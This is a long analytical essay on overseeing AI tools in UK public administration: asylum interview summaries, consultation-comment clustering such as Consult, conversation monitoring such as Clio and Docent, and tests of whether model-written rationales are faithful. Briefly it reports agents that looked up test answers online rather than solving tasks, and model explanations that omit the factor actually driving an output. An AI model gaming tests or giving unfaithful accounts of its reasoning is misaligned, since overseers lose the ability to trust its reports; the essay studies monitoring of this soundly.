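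The pilot did not show that decisions were as good with the tool as without it. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions in both groups, but they checked only a sample, and the evaluation doesn't give its size. Even if they had checked every logged case, the comparison group had only 95, so a difference of three or four percentage points could easily have been chance. The barristers also wanted the Home Office to measure whether the tools had identified the facts that mattered to each claim, which counting upheld decisions does not do.

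A small drop in quality could cancel the savings. The barristers cite a newspaper estimate that an asylum appeal costs about £4,000. If an hour of a caseworker's time costs £30 (an assumed figure), saving 23 minutes is worth £11.50, and one extra appeal in every 350 cases would wipe out the benefit. The Home Office acknowledged that it needed a larger sample to judge value for money. It recommended fixing the tools' known limitations before a full rollout and monitoring the tools closely afterwards.

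### Error rates after the launch

Open Rights Group wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, so it had a reason to look for bad results. But its evidence comes from the government, in two letters from ministers and in answers to eleven parliamentary questions from two MPs and a series of freedom of information requests.

Home Office experts checked 203 interview summaries between April and July 2026. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), a blog post that draws on the same replies, reports that the experts failed 45 (22%) and passed 139, which leaves 19 unexplained. Summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second review, where 30 out of 56 failed. If all 45 original failures went to second review, at least 15 of them did not fail again, so the experts seem to have disagreed fairly often about what was good enough.

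*Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, from the immigration law news publisher Electronic Immigration Network (EIN), reports that Open Rights Group compares the pilot's 9% with 22% at the first review and 15% (30 out of 203) after the second. The rates are not directly comparable because the tests differed. A live summary fails if the experts consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it a low score for factual consistency. They also score its relevance, including whether it left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot make it fail. In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary.

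Illingworth rightly treats this as a serious gap, although an expert might well call a summary useless because it omitted the central part of the claim. The 45 failures probably include some of these omissions, and the 139 passes could include others. The live results therefore do not prove that the tool became less accurate after the pilot, but they do mean that ministers can no longer rely on 9% as the likely rate of unusable summaries.

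Open Rights Group says the experts checked 0.3% of the summaries produced from April to July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries there were, so this is an estimate that divides the 203 checked by about 70,000, which is four months of cases at the average monthly rate. The tool went live on 27 April and ran for only a little over three of those months, which would raise the share to nearly 0.4%. Some cases may also have needed no summary. But the experts would have checked more than 1% only if the tool had produced fewer than 20,300 summaries. A small random sample can still give a useful error rate, but it leaves caseworkers to find almost all the faulty summaries.

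The policy search has had less scrutiny. In its pilot, 79% of the 39 users surveyed were confident that its answers reflected the country notes, but the pilot did not measure accuracy. Norris told MPs in April that experts were still testing the tool. By August, his successor, Anna Turley, had confirmed that this testing had stopped.

Open Rights Group also found that the average monthly number of initial decisions since April was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025. This is weak evidence against the tools, because staffing and the mix of cases also affect output. But ministers cannot use it to support the claim that the tools have made the system faster.

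### The Home Office's replies

The Home Office's main defence is that a human remains in control. Norris said that caseworkers cannot use the summary tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Regular quality checks assess whether they considered every document submitted to support the claim. When the barristers' opinion came out, a spokesperson said that AI "will not decide asylum claims" and would help trained officials make faster, high-quality decisions (Newswav).

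Alsherif, who works for Open Rights Group, and Deen object in *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the source. Their objection is compatible with Norris's answer, because a caseworker can read a transcript without comparing it with the summary line by line. Illingworth says the monthly quality check does not cover the summary either.

Illingworth also overstates the case in arguing that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript. People read a long account faster when they already know its outline, and a caseworker who conducted the interview may only need a reminder. But the pilot did not record how much of the 23 minutes saved came from faster reading and how much from skipped pages. The barristers want an audit trail of the steps each caseworker took, which would reveal anyone who never opened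 the transcript, but not someone who opened it and skimmed.

The minister cited a general training course called "AI for all". Alsherif and Deen say he gave no detail about its content, length or assessment, and they want guidance specific to asylum cases. Open Rights Group says ministers' letters and the freedom of information replies gave conflicting accounts of the training.

As evidence of monitoring, the Home Office cites its experts' checks and an inbox where caseworkers can report errors. Norris also said that the Cabinet Office's evaluation specialists had agreed the methods used in the pilots. According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports in four months. If the failure rate is anywhere near 22% across tens of thousands of cases, seven reports are far too few to reflect the number of faults. Caseworkers may not notice the faults, or may correct them without reporting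 them. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". That would be a good reason to delay an audit of a pilot, but every caseworker now has the tools.

### A missing sentence

In an invented case, a woman tells the Home Office at her screening interview that the police in her country began looking for her in June. On page 12 of the transcript of her main interview, she says that the police first came to her house in March. On page 31, when asked about her family, she adds, "In March they only wanted my brother. Nobody asked for me until June."

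The AI summary includes the statement from page 12, "The police first came to the applicant's home in March," but omits the one from page 31. The summary's sentence is accurate, and the applicant has told a consistent story throughout. But when the caseworker compares the summary with the screening record, he or she sees two different dates for the start of her troubles. This apparent discrepancy could decide the claim, which depends on whether she is telling the truth.

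A false statement would have been easier to catch. If the summary had reported that the police arrested her in March, the caseworker could have searched the transcript for "arrest" and found nothing, or checked page 12 if the summary had cited it. In a real case from July 2026, British authorities refused asylum to a Moroccan woman and her child on the basis of a document that an AI had invented, according to a *Guardian* story relayed by Russia's state news agency, RIA Novosti, in *СМИ* (2026). That refusal may not have involved either of these tools, but a lawyer can look for a named document and show that it does not exist.

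A reference does not help the caseworker notice a sentence missing from the summary. If she follows the reference to page 12, she finds exactly what is in the summary and has less reason to keep reading. To find the problem, she has to read page 31 and realise that it explains the difference in dates. If she has already noted an inconsistency, automation bias may lead her to pass over the explanation.

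It is also harder to prove that an omission is an error. A false statement is an error however minor it is, but every summary leaves things out, and a two-page summary of a 50-page interview has to leave out almost everything. Anyone who objects to an omission must therefore show that the missing passage mattered, which depends on the rest of the case. The line about the brother would be trivial if the screening record had not mentioned June. A model given only the main transcript could not have known about that record.

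To explain why a model might drop such a passage, the barristers cite research that language models can neglect information in the middle of a long text and struggle with ambiguity and implied meaning. They suggest a tool that would index the transcript instead of rewriting it, for example by listing the paragraphs where the applicant describes torture. An index can also miss a passage, but it would send the caseworker to the woman's own words. An entry for "police visits" that listed pages 12 and 31 would have prevented this mistake.

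### The case for telling applicants

The woman herself is the person most likely to notice the missing sentence, but asylum seekers do not receive the summaries. Turley confirmed in August that they "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claims. The Home Office has said it need not tell them because the tool is an additional aid and the caseworker still has to review the full transcript.

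Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, the barristers who wrote the opinion, think this is probably unlawful. They argue that, because applicants have so much to lose, procedural fairness gives them a right to know that the Home Office is using AI on their claim and how, and to see the text the AI produces. This argument is strongest for interview summaries, because applicants can readily correct accounts of what they said. The barristers also argue that a decision based on a faulty summary may contain a material error of fact, and that the *Tameside* duty to inquire requires the Home Office to measure the tools' accuracy.

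The barristers also make an argument from data protection law. A summary of an asylum interview contains personal data, often about religion, politics or sexuality. The UK GDPR requires such data to be accurate and gives people rights to see it and have it corrected. These rights apply even when a human makes the decision, unlike the safeguards for solely automated decisions in Article 22C. The law makes an exemption where using the rights would be likely to prejudice immigration control, but the barristers cannot see how it would apply here. In principle, the woman could therefore ask for her summary, but she would need to know that it existed.

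The Home Office has a reasonable answer to the fairness argument. Applicants can get the transcript and the recording, and a refusal comes in writing. If the caseworker has read the whole transcript, the summary is only a working note, like one a colleague might write. Sending it to every applicant would take time and invite disputes about wording that had no effect on the decision. The barristers accept part of this, saying there is no problem if the caseworker uses the summary as an aid but properly considers all the original material.

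The dispute therefore depends largely on what caseworkers do in practice, and the Home Office has better access to evidence of this than applicants do. Its answer would be more convincing if it could show that caseworkers read the transcripts in full. Until it can, disclosure seems safer, at least when the Home Office intends to refuse a claim. An applicant could then respond to a short document before the decision, which would be much cheaper than an appeal. But the opinion is advice to a campaigning client and does not bind a court.

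### Who could object, and when

The caseworker has the first opportunity to dispute the summary. She also has the transcript and the screening record, and she can disregard the summary without anyone's permission. But she may lack time and experience. The borders inspectorate found that 882 asylum decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, an annual rate of 42.2%, and that those who left had typically stayed about 11 months (EIN). The person who conducted an interview may therefore have left before the claim is decided, and the replacement depends more heavily on the written record. Page references would help her check what is in the summary, but to check for omissions she would need negative provenance, such as a list of the passages the tool had not used.

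The applicant can correct the interview record but not the summary. She can next dispute an error if she is refused, and how well depends on how specific the refusal letter is. She can point to page 31 if the letter mentions the conflict between March and June, but if it only calls her account "inconsistent" and gives no dates, she and her lawyer have to guess what the problem is. Courts expect more in asylum cases than *Porter* requires in planning, and the reasoning should show that the Home Office properly considered every factor that might help the applicant. She therefore has a good argument against a vague letter, but she still won't know that the error began with a summary.

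The country notes used in the policy search are public, so the applicant's lawyer can compare the refusal with the relevant note and find an exception that the caseworker overlooked. But the lawyer cannot see the caseworker's query or the software's answer, and so cannot tell whether the software left out the exception or the caseworker ignored it.

On appeal, the First-tier Tribunal can hear the woman's evidence, read the transcript and reach its own view, so it is good at correcting individual mistakes. A judge who reads page 31 can accept her explanation without asking for the summary or knowing that AI was involved. The tribunal is therefore unlikely to discover a fault in the tool, especially as it sees only the people who appeal. EIN reports that Amnesty UK has warned that the Immigration and Asylum Bill would remove independent judicial scrutiny of Home Office decisions, which would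 make errors at the first stage more serious.

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration is better placed to find patterns, because the inspector reports on the whole system and could compare many summaries with their transcripts, including in cases where nobody appealed. Open Rights Group said in October that no independent inspection of the tools had taken place, and it asked the Home Office to request one. The inspectorate already publishes outside experts' reviews of some of the country information behind the policy search, such as those on Afghanistan and Colombia in its *Inspection report on Home Office country of origin information* of December 2025. These reviews can show that a note is sound, but not that the tool's answer preserves the note's qualifications.

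To find omissions, an inspector would have to do more than mark the summaries for accuracy. The inspector could, for example, have an experienced caseworker first read each transcript and screening record without the summary, and list the facts on which the claim depends. The inspector could then count how many of those facts the summary left out. The caseworker's list would include the woman's explanation on page 31, which an expert who started with the summary might never look for.

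## Grouping public comments and AI conversations

An expert can check an asylum summary against a single transcript, but checking is harder when software sorts thousands of texts by different people into groups. A UK government consultation, in which a department asks for views before settling a policy, can draw more than 100,000 responses, and AI companies hold millions of conversations between their models and the public. Officials and safety staff mostly see the names and sizes of the groups. To dispute a group, they need to know how the software assigned each text to it.

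### From pairs of texts to a named group

Clustering usually starts from embeddings, the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent texts. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*. For two vectors *a* and *b*, it is (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|), the sum from the care-home example divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

Each score measures the similarity of only one pair, so the software needs a rule for turning pairs into groups. Suppose the care regulator has three reports. In A, a resident gets her tablets twice. In B, an agency nurse on her first shift gives a resident his tablets twice. In C, an agency nurse on her first shift calls a resident by the wrong name. A and B have a similarity of 0.86, B and C 0.82, and A and C only 0.60.

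A rule called *single linkage* links any pair above a similarity threshold, and anything linked to one member of a group joins the whole group. At a threshold of 0.80, A is linked to B and B to C, so all three are grouped together even though A and C are unlike. At 0.85, C drops out, and at 0.87 there is no group. Depending on the threshold, an inspector would read that the regulator had three linked reports, two, or none, and the note would not include the threshold used.

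Other rules can produce different groups from the same scores. *Complete linkage* requires every pair in a group to pass the threshold, while *average linkage* requires a new text's average score with the existing members to pass it. C's average with A and B is 0.71, so both rules exclude it at a threshold of 0.80. *K-means* has no threshold. Instead, a person chooses the number of groups, and the software places that many centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. It puts every text in a group, even one that resembles no other. HDBSCAN, which looks for dense regions, can leave isolated texts ungrouped.

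The UK's Department for Transport compared several of these methods while building a tool to analyse consultation responses. Its developers had a language model split each response into separate points, then embedded and clustered the points. The department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports that k-means recovered 81% of the themes in the human analysis, HDBSCAN 64%, and hierarchical clustering, which builds groups from the bottom up, 58%. To set the cutoff for the hierarchical method, the developers compared 30 values using the *silhouette score*, which is higher when texts sit closer to their own group than to the next one. This is better than picking a round number, but groups that score well may still not divide the responses in a way that helps an official answer the question at hand.

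A language model then reads some members of each group and writes a label. It may write "double doses of medicine" if it reads reports A and B, or "agency staff who don't know residents" if it reads B and C. Each label is true of two of the three reports.

An overseer can therefore dispute a group's membership, its boundary or its label, and she needs different information for each. To show that C doesn't belong with the medicine complaints, she has to read C. To object to the boundary, she needs the rule and the threshold, and preferably the groups that other settings would have produced. To object to the label, she has to compare it with every member. Fixing one can leave the others wrong. If she removes C by hand, the 0.80 threshold will still chain unlike reports together in the rest of the regulator's files.

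### How Consult assigns themes

Consult, the consultation tool built by the UK government's Incubator for AI, does not use similarity thresholds. The team first tried BERTopic, a clustering program, according to an official record from the science and technology department (DSIT's *Consult*). Users found BERTopic's topics hard to understand and could not easily substitute their own. It was also difficult to assign several topics to one response.

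Consult instead uses a series of prompts to a language model, which was GPT-4o when DSIT published the record in May 2025. The model classifies each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, drafts topics from batches of responses, merges similar topics and rewords them neutrally. Officials edit and approve the list. The model then goes through the responses again, assigning each one the topics that apply and giving a reason.

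In this design, each theme is named before comments are assigned to it, and its wording determines which comments belong. An official can dispute what "freedom of choice" covers much more easily than a cutoff of 0.80. But the wording is also a setting, and the Department for Transport, whose final tool also relies entirely on language models, found that minor changes to its prompts affected the results.

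*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first test of Consult on a live consultation, about Scottish regulation of non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Four officials reviewed the themes. Six then split the responses between them, saw the themes Consult had ticked for each one and corrected the ticks where they disagreed. They spent a median of 23 seconds per response and left the ticks unchanged for 60% of responses.

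The evaluators summarised the agreement with an *F1 score*. For each response, *recall* (R) is the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found, and *precision* (P) is the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. F1 is 2PR/(P + R). If the reviewer assigns two themes and Consult finds one of them and no others, recall is 0.5, precision is 1 and F1 is 0.67. The average F1 score over all responses was 0.76.

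The corrections moved most themes by about one place or less in the ranking, an effect Makinson and colleagues call negligible. But they changed the top theme for the question the paper uses as an illustration. Consult put theme A first with 318 responses and theme B second with 277. After the corrections, B led with 329 and A had 250, so a minister who asked for the public's main concern would have received a different answer. In four of the six questions, one theme moved by four or five places, and in another question the largest move was two places.

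The officials also had trouble with the boundaries of the themes. They started with three example responses for each theme, asked for more and got ten. In some cases they also wanted to know why Consult had put a response under a theme. They could not edit the themes after approving them, so they felt the list had to be perfect. Afterwards they thought they should have changed the original list less.

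### Agreement with reviewers and among them

Later tests compared Consult's agreement with reviewers to the reviewers' agreement with each other. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes the largest test, in which 125 reviewers reviewed 87,738 responses to a Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) consultation on disability benefits. A government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, reports the results of another test, which used responses to the Independent Water Commission, a review of the water industry in England and Wales.

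| Test | Software and reviewers | Reviewers and each other |
|---|---|---|
| Early Consult test, 200 responses to each of three questions | Same themes as a senior adviser 62% of the time | Two labellers agreed with each other 62% of the time, and with the senior adviser 70–73% |
| Scottish consultation | F1 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water Commission | F1 0.79 and 0.82, with two groups | F1 0.74 |
| DWP consultation | F1 0.816; 73% of responses unchanged | F1 0.710; 65% identical |

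The DWP test does not establish that Consult agrees with people better than people agree with each other, although the later figures seem to show this. Both reviewers in each pair started from the ticks Consult had supplied. Two people who edit copies of the same draft will often end up further from each other than either is from the draft, because each makes changes that the other does not. This could happen even if the draft were mediocre. The two comparisons also came from separate phases of the test, and officials gave feedback on the themes in between.

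The press release has a similar weakness. It reports that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups on the water responses almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. Consult's figure was easier to reach because Consult could match either group, while each group could match only the other.

The Department for Transport's evaluation suggests that seeing the tool's choices influences reviewers. The tool's F1 was 0.75 when people had assigned the themes without seeing its choices, and 0.93 when reviewers started from its choices and corrected them. The figures come from different consultations, so the gap may have other causes, but the department warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a starting value.

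In the DWP evaluation, two people reviewed a sample of responses collected by a campaign website. Consult's F1 score was about 0.46 against one reviewer and 0.42 against the other, while the reviewers scored about 0.48 against each other. In the next phase, with one reviewer per response, Consult's score rose to about 0.86. The Incubator for AI calls the findings "sufficiently encouraging" but does not explain the increase. Better themes, different reviewers or less careful checking could each have contributed, and an overseer would want to know which before relying on the higher figure.

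Even so, the evaluations support the best defence of these tools, which is that people who sort comments by hand also disagree. In the early Consult test, the two labellers also made procedural errors, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place, in 29 of 1,200 cases. The Department for Transport measured agreement using Cohen's kappa and a similar measure for three coders, both of which correct for chance. Kappa is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.52 between people and 0.56 between the tool and people. Raw agreement was 92% in both cases, but most themes are absent from most responses, so two coders agree most of the time just by leaving the same boxes empty.

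People also rarely record why they put a comment in a group. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, told Government Executive (2026) that contractors for American agencies used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces. The sorted pieces did not show why the contractors had grouped them that way. Consult's reviewers worked with tick boxes, whereas Consult generates reasons for its choices, though these may not reflect how it made them. People can record their reasons when asked to. The Department for Transport required its reviewers to write a comment justifying every theme they approved.

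This reply shows that it's unreasonable to demand a perfectly correct grouping, but an overseer still needs to see just as much. If two competent readers differ on a third of the responses, a figure such as "318 responses" is only approximate, and the reader should know that. A model that misreads a phrase may also misread it in every response, whereas people's errors vary from one coder to the next. Some reviewers at the Department for Transport complained that the tool read "too much between the lines". The developers had hoped to flag doubtful cases using the probabilities the model gave its own answers, but these were close to 100% for every answer they tested, including the wrong ones.

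### One comment and five thousand

Agreement scores and rankings reward a tool for handling common themes well. The law on consultation often turns on an uncommon one.

English courts apply four requirements from a 1985 case, *Gunning*, which the UK Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley* (2014). An authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take the results into account.

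The judges decided part of *Kohler* (2018), a challenge to the closure of police stations across London, on the fourth requirement. They criticised the whole consultation and said that the summary of responses "was not adequate", the Enfield Independent reported. They still upheld 36 of the closures, but quashed the decision on Wimbledon because the Mayor's office had failed to consider a material point about that station, according to the Local Government Lawyer's *Decision to close 36 police stations in London lawful, Divisional Court rules*.

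The local Liberal Democrats had made this point, arguing that Wimbledon police station should not close until someone had properly assessed the effect of new technology. Police Professional's *High Court orders Mayor to reconsider closing police station* adds that the judges accepted the same point could have applied to other stations, but let those closures stand because there was no evidence that anyone had raised it about them.

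The number of people who make an argument doesn't show whether it is new or would change the decision. Suppose 5,000 people object to closing a front desk because crime is rising. An authority that has thought properly about rising crime has dealt with the substance of all 5,000 responses. If one more person points out that nobody has assessed the technology meant to replace the desk, the authority has a new question, which it can't answer by counting responses. Counts are still useful for showing which issues are controversial, and 200 accounts of the same injury are better evidence of a danger than one.

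American law reaches a similar position. A federal agency that proposes a rule must usually publish it, take comments and respond to the significant ones when it issues the final version, as an article in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* explains. Levin, in a *Yale Law Journal* essay, describes this duty as part of the gloss that courts and agencies have added to the Administrative Procedure Act over eight decades. In *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), a federal appeals court treated a comment as significant if, assuming it were true, it would be relevant to the decision and require a change in the proposed rule. An agency can answer 40,000 identical letters in one paragraph, but it must also respond to a single engineer who shows that its cost estimate used the wrong units.

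Some agencies sort comments by the commenter's position on the rule, which would tell them little about this. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. If the engineer supports the rule, her comment would go into the group that an official looking for objections has least reason to open.

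Consult's record on rare views is mixed. In the Scottish test, Consult and the reviewers could label a response "Other" if its point was missing from the list of themes. Consult did so 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. Some of the reviewers' labels were mistakes or marked general expressions of disapproval. The reviewers later thought that Consult had included most of the missing points in a longer list, but that the final merging removed them.

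In the DWP test, reviewers marked 4.5% of responses "None of the above", an option Consult did not have. The Incubator for AI reasonably took the low figure as reassurance that no common theme was missing, but 4.5% of the 70,738 responses in that phase is about 3,200 responses with a substantive point outside the list. One person could read them all in about 17 hours at the median speed of 19 seconds each, but they would be hard to find in a consultation where nobody has checked every response. The evaluation also left themes below 5% out of its rankings, so a point that 200 out of 5,000 people made would not have counted in them.

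The Department for Transport deals with rare views more directly. Its tool looks for what the developers call "golden insights", points that only a few people raise but that may matter for policy. Across four consultations and similar exercises, reviewers approved 749 of them, alongside 480 main themes. The department reports that the tool found 90% of the approved golden insights, but this figure doesn't measure how many it missed overall, because reviewers read only a random sample of responses in the larger exercises. The department's guidance suggests that, for 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, a sample of 120 gives about 95% confidence that every main theme will appear. A point raised in only one response would have a 2.4% chance of being in that sample.

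The Consultation Institute, which advises on public consultation, argues that conscientious consideration has not taken place if decision-makers receive an AI summary that misrepresents or omits what people said. *Kohler* suggests that this is slightly too broad, since an inadequate summary did not invalidate the other closures. A challenger needs to identify a material point that the authority overlooked. Officials may also have read the important responses themselves. The water review team, for example, reviewed stakeholders' responses by hand as well as using Consult. Manual review of this kind protects organisations better than it protects a member of the public with an unusual argument, who depends on the software picking it up or on officials happening to sample it.

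It is also hard for her to object. DSIT says Consult has no appeals process because it makes no decisions, and refers complaints about responses to the department running the consultation. But she knows better than anyone what she meant. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that the people represented in an AI synthesis should be able to contest it and that readers should be able to trace it to the evidence. A department could partly achieve this by telling each respondent which themes it had recorded for her response. Overseers such as judges or parliamentary committees have a different task, because they need to find the points that fit no theme.

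DSIT acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that officials properly read and consider every response. The Incubator for AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* says that the team is testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider rollout in 2027. That leaves time to address the concerns. The pressure to use such tools will be strong because they save time. MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that PlanAI, a tool for consultations on local plans, cut the time needed to analyse responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes in its first trial.

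### Conversations that the reviewer cannot open

Companies that oversee AI models have a similar sorting problem, made harder because the texts are often private. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, a system for finding patterns in how people use its Claude models without staff reading their conversations.

Clio follows the clustering recipe closely. A language model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Clio embeds the summaries and groups them with k-means, and a model writes a title and description for each group. Clio then discards groups that represent too few users or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. When Anthropic's researchers tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew, it reconstructed the mix of topics with about 94% accuracy. This is good evidence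 that Clio can recover broad patterns, but it is weaker evidence about real conversations because they have no known correct grouping.

Grouping can reveal patterns that no single conversation would show. Anthropic reported that Clio had helped it find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although the individual conversations did not clearly break its rules. The minimum group size protects someone with an unusual and identifiable problem, but it also hides a dangerous request that only one person has made. Anthropic needs other safeguards for those cases, just as a department needs a way to find a new argument that appears in only one comment.

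In January 2026, Anthropic researchers reported that they had searched 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that Claude was distorting people's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. An outside reader who thinks the definition of "severe" is too narrow, or that the model applying it missed cases, cannot read the conversations to check.

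Docent, which the non-profit research lab Transluce introduced in March 2025, analyses transcripts of AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks). A reviewer describes what she is looking for in ordinary language, such as "the agent cheated on the task". A language model reads the transcripts and returns matches with references to the relevant passages, and Docent can group the matches. In the version Transluce first described, the reviewer could also change a transcript at a chosen step and rerun the agent from there to test whether a suspected cause made a difference.

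| | Consult | Clio | Docent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the underlying text | Yes, next to its themes | Not in ordinary research; a few authorised staff have more access for safety investigations | Yes, at the cited passage |
| Move an item | Yes, by changing a tick | No, because the analyst sees only groups | Indirectly, by rewriting the search description |
| Rerun the analysis | Officials could not change approved themes in the Scottish test | Anthropic can; outsiders don't have the conversations | Yes |

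Much of the difference comes from the material being analyzed. Docent's transcripts usually come from tests and don't contain anything the public has confided, so there is less reason to hide them. Anthropic has a good reason to keep most of its staff from reading real conversations. That reason applies less strongly to an independent auditor with a duty of confidentiality, who could check a sample of conversations against their assigned groups and publish only the error rate.

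The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a 2025 project that compared agents on many tests, used Docent to examine agents' logs. Some agents had searched the internet for the test instead of solving the task. Whether that counts as cheating depends on the instructions the agent received. If the reviewer changes her description from "cheated" to "looked for the answers online", the number of matches may change as sharply as the number of linked reports did between 0.80 and 0.85. But she wrote the description herself and can open every transcript that was added or dropped.

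## Whether generated explanations give real grounds for challenge

Consult writes a reason for every theme it assigns to a consultation response, and an official who doubts the theme will probably read the reason first. That reason helps her only if it gives her something to dispute. Legal scholars disagree about whether text from a language model can give her that, and researchers have tested parts of the disagreement experimentally.

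### The argument over imitation

In *Generative AI, Explainability, and Score-Based Natural Language Processing in Benefits Administration*, Pasquale and Malgieri (2024) argue that generated explanations do not give real grounds for challenge. They imagine a benefits agency that scores disability claims by the words in them. An applicant needs 100 points to qualify, and evidence that she can walk subtracts 50. If her records also show that she uses a walker and can go only 300 feet, the deduction might fall to 25. A person could follow that reasoning, but a system that learned from huge numbers of past cases would add exceptions, and exceptions to the exceptions, until nobody could explain a score in words. The agency might then give the claim and the result to a language model and ask it to write an opinion in the style of past decisions.

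Pasquale and Malgieri would reject the opinion even if it were fluent and right about the law, because the model would have written it to fit a result that came from somewhere else. They argue that even if better models avoided invented facts and bias, the lack of authenticity would still be "an insuperable normative hurdle". They also worry that officials have less occasion to reconsider a decision when a tool drafts the reasons. They would let an agency use such scores to grant urgent claims quickly without written reasons, but never to refuse a plausible claim.

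Pasquale (2025), in *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?*, applies the argument to a tool that Nevada planned to use for unemployment benefit appeals. The tool would draft rulings from hearing transcripts and evidence, cutting the process from three hours to five minutes, and a human referee would review each draft. Pasquale cites an Australian case, *Tickner v Chapman*, in which a minister who had to consider people's representations relied on a summary of them. The judges held that this was not enough because he had considered "someone else's view of them". Pasquale accepts that a minister need not read every page of a 700-page submission, but thinks the minister must engage with the arguments that could decide the case.

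*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with human officials. When an examiner refuses a disability claim, nobody can verify that her stated reasons match her actual reasoning, and psychologists have found that people often can't report what influenced their judgments. Courts therefore ask for records, explanations and replies to objections. Caputo calls this "accountability for what experts say they did, not for what they actually did", and adds that experienced officials learn to write documents that survive review. A model, by contrast, is a set of calculations that researchers can inspect. *Interpretability*, the study of how a neural network processes information, might one day let an overseer see whether a model really considered an objection. Caputo acknowledges that the field is young and its techniques give limited insight into large models.

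Pasquale and Malgieri chose the scenario that best suits their argument. One system produces the score and another explains it without access to how it was produced, so the explanation would match the cause only by luck. Many tools work differently. In Consult, the same model picks the theme and writes the reason. In a benefits system with fixed rules, the agency can work out exactly which rules led to a refusal. We would need experiments to find out how closely the text matches the cause in these systems, and the fact that a model generates one word at a time doesn't settle it. Pasquale and Malgieri's point about the official needs no experiment, because a referee who signs a draft without thinking about the case has not decided it, even if the draft is accurate.

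Caputo's comparison with people is fair, but courts can also question people under oath. Lawyers questioned Fox and McDonald this way about the humanities grants, and their answers became important evidence. Putting the same questions to a model only produces more generated text. However, anyone with access to a model can rerun it from the same state with one fact changed, thousands of times, which is impossible with an official. This works without looking inside the model, which matters to a body like the Home Office that relies on a supplier's model. To check for what he calls "hallucinated rationales", Caputo similarly recommends comparing the explanation generated for a decision with the model's behaviour in similar cases.

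### Plausible, faithful and useful

A rationale is *plausible* if a competent reader finds it convincing, *faithful* if it reflects what actually produced the output, and *useful for challenge* if it gives somebody grounds to dispute the result. A rationale can have some of these properties and lack others. Suppose a model recommends an urgent inspection of the care company because of "repeated double doses". An inspector will find this plausible, since double doses are dangerous. It is faithful only if the double doses influenced the recommendation. It becomes useful for challenge when it identifies the complaints, because the company can then show that the nurse in one of those cases never gave the second dose.

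A tester checks faithfulness by changing the input and running the model again. If altering only the stated reason usually changes the output, the reason was *necessary*. If keeping the stated reason and removing the other evidence usually leaves the output the same, the reason was *sufficient*. Each score is the fraction of runs that give that result.

Suppose the care company's file also mentions high staff turnover and a critical newspaper article. The model's rationale cites the double doses first and the turnover second. On the unaltered file, it recommends an urgent inspection in ten runs out of ten. The tester then makes these changes:

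| Factor | Place in the rationale | Output changed when the tester altered only this factor | Output stayed the same when the tester kept only this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double doses | First | 1 run in 10 | 2 runs in 10 |
| Staff turnover | Second | 0 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Newspaper article | Not mentioned | 9 in 10 | 8 in 10 |

The article drove the recommendation, but the rationale didn't mention it. An inspector who read only the rationale would probably have approved the recommendation. With the table, the company could argue that press coverage is not a proper reason for an urgent inspection.

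The runs on the unaltered file are essential. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that the same model can give different answers and explanations for the same input, and that removing a comma can change an answer. If the model had recommended an urgent inspection in only eight of the ten original runs, a change in one or two later runs would not show that altering the file had an effect.

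The necessity test also misses reasons when more than one is sufficient on its own. If the double doses and the article would each have been enough alone, altering just one would leave the recommendation in place. Both would score zero for necessity, although both were real reasons. The sufficiency test would find them, so a tester needs to run both tests.

### How well stated reasons match behaviour

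Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, ran both tests at the bank BNY. In one task, a model read 18 facts about an invented client and chose one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, which resembles safety review at an AI company, it scored an invented chatbot prompt for risk from 1 to 5. Each prompt combined an ordinary request with three or four risky elements, such as personal data or a request for illegal advice. Each task had 100 cases. The model also had to rank the three factors that had influenced it most. The team tested eight set-ups, four of them GPT-5.4 with different amounts of reasoning, and ran each altered input three times.

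The stated order agreed only partly with the measured influence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the average correlation in the adviser task was about 0.35 for both necessity and sufficiency. In the prompt task, it was 0.43 for necessity and 0.58 for sufficiency. In 57.6% of the adviser cases and 25.8% of the prompt cases, the model left out a factor that was more necessary than the weakest one it named.

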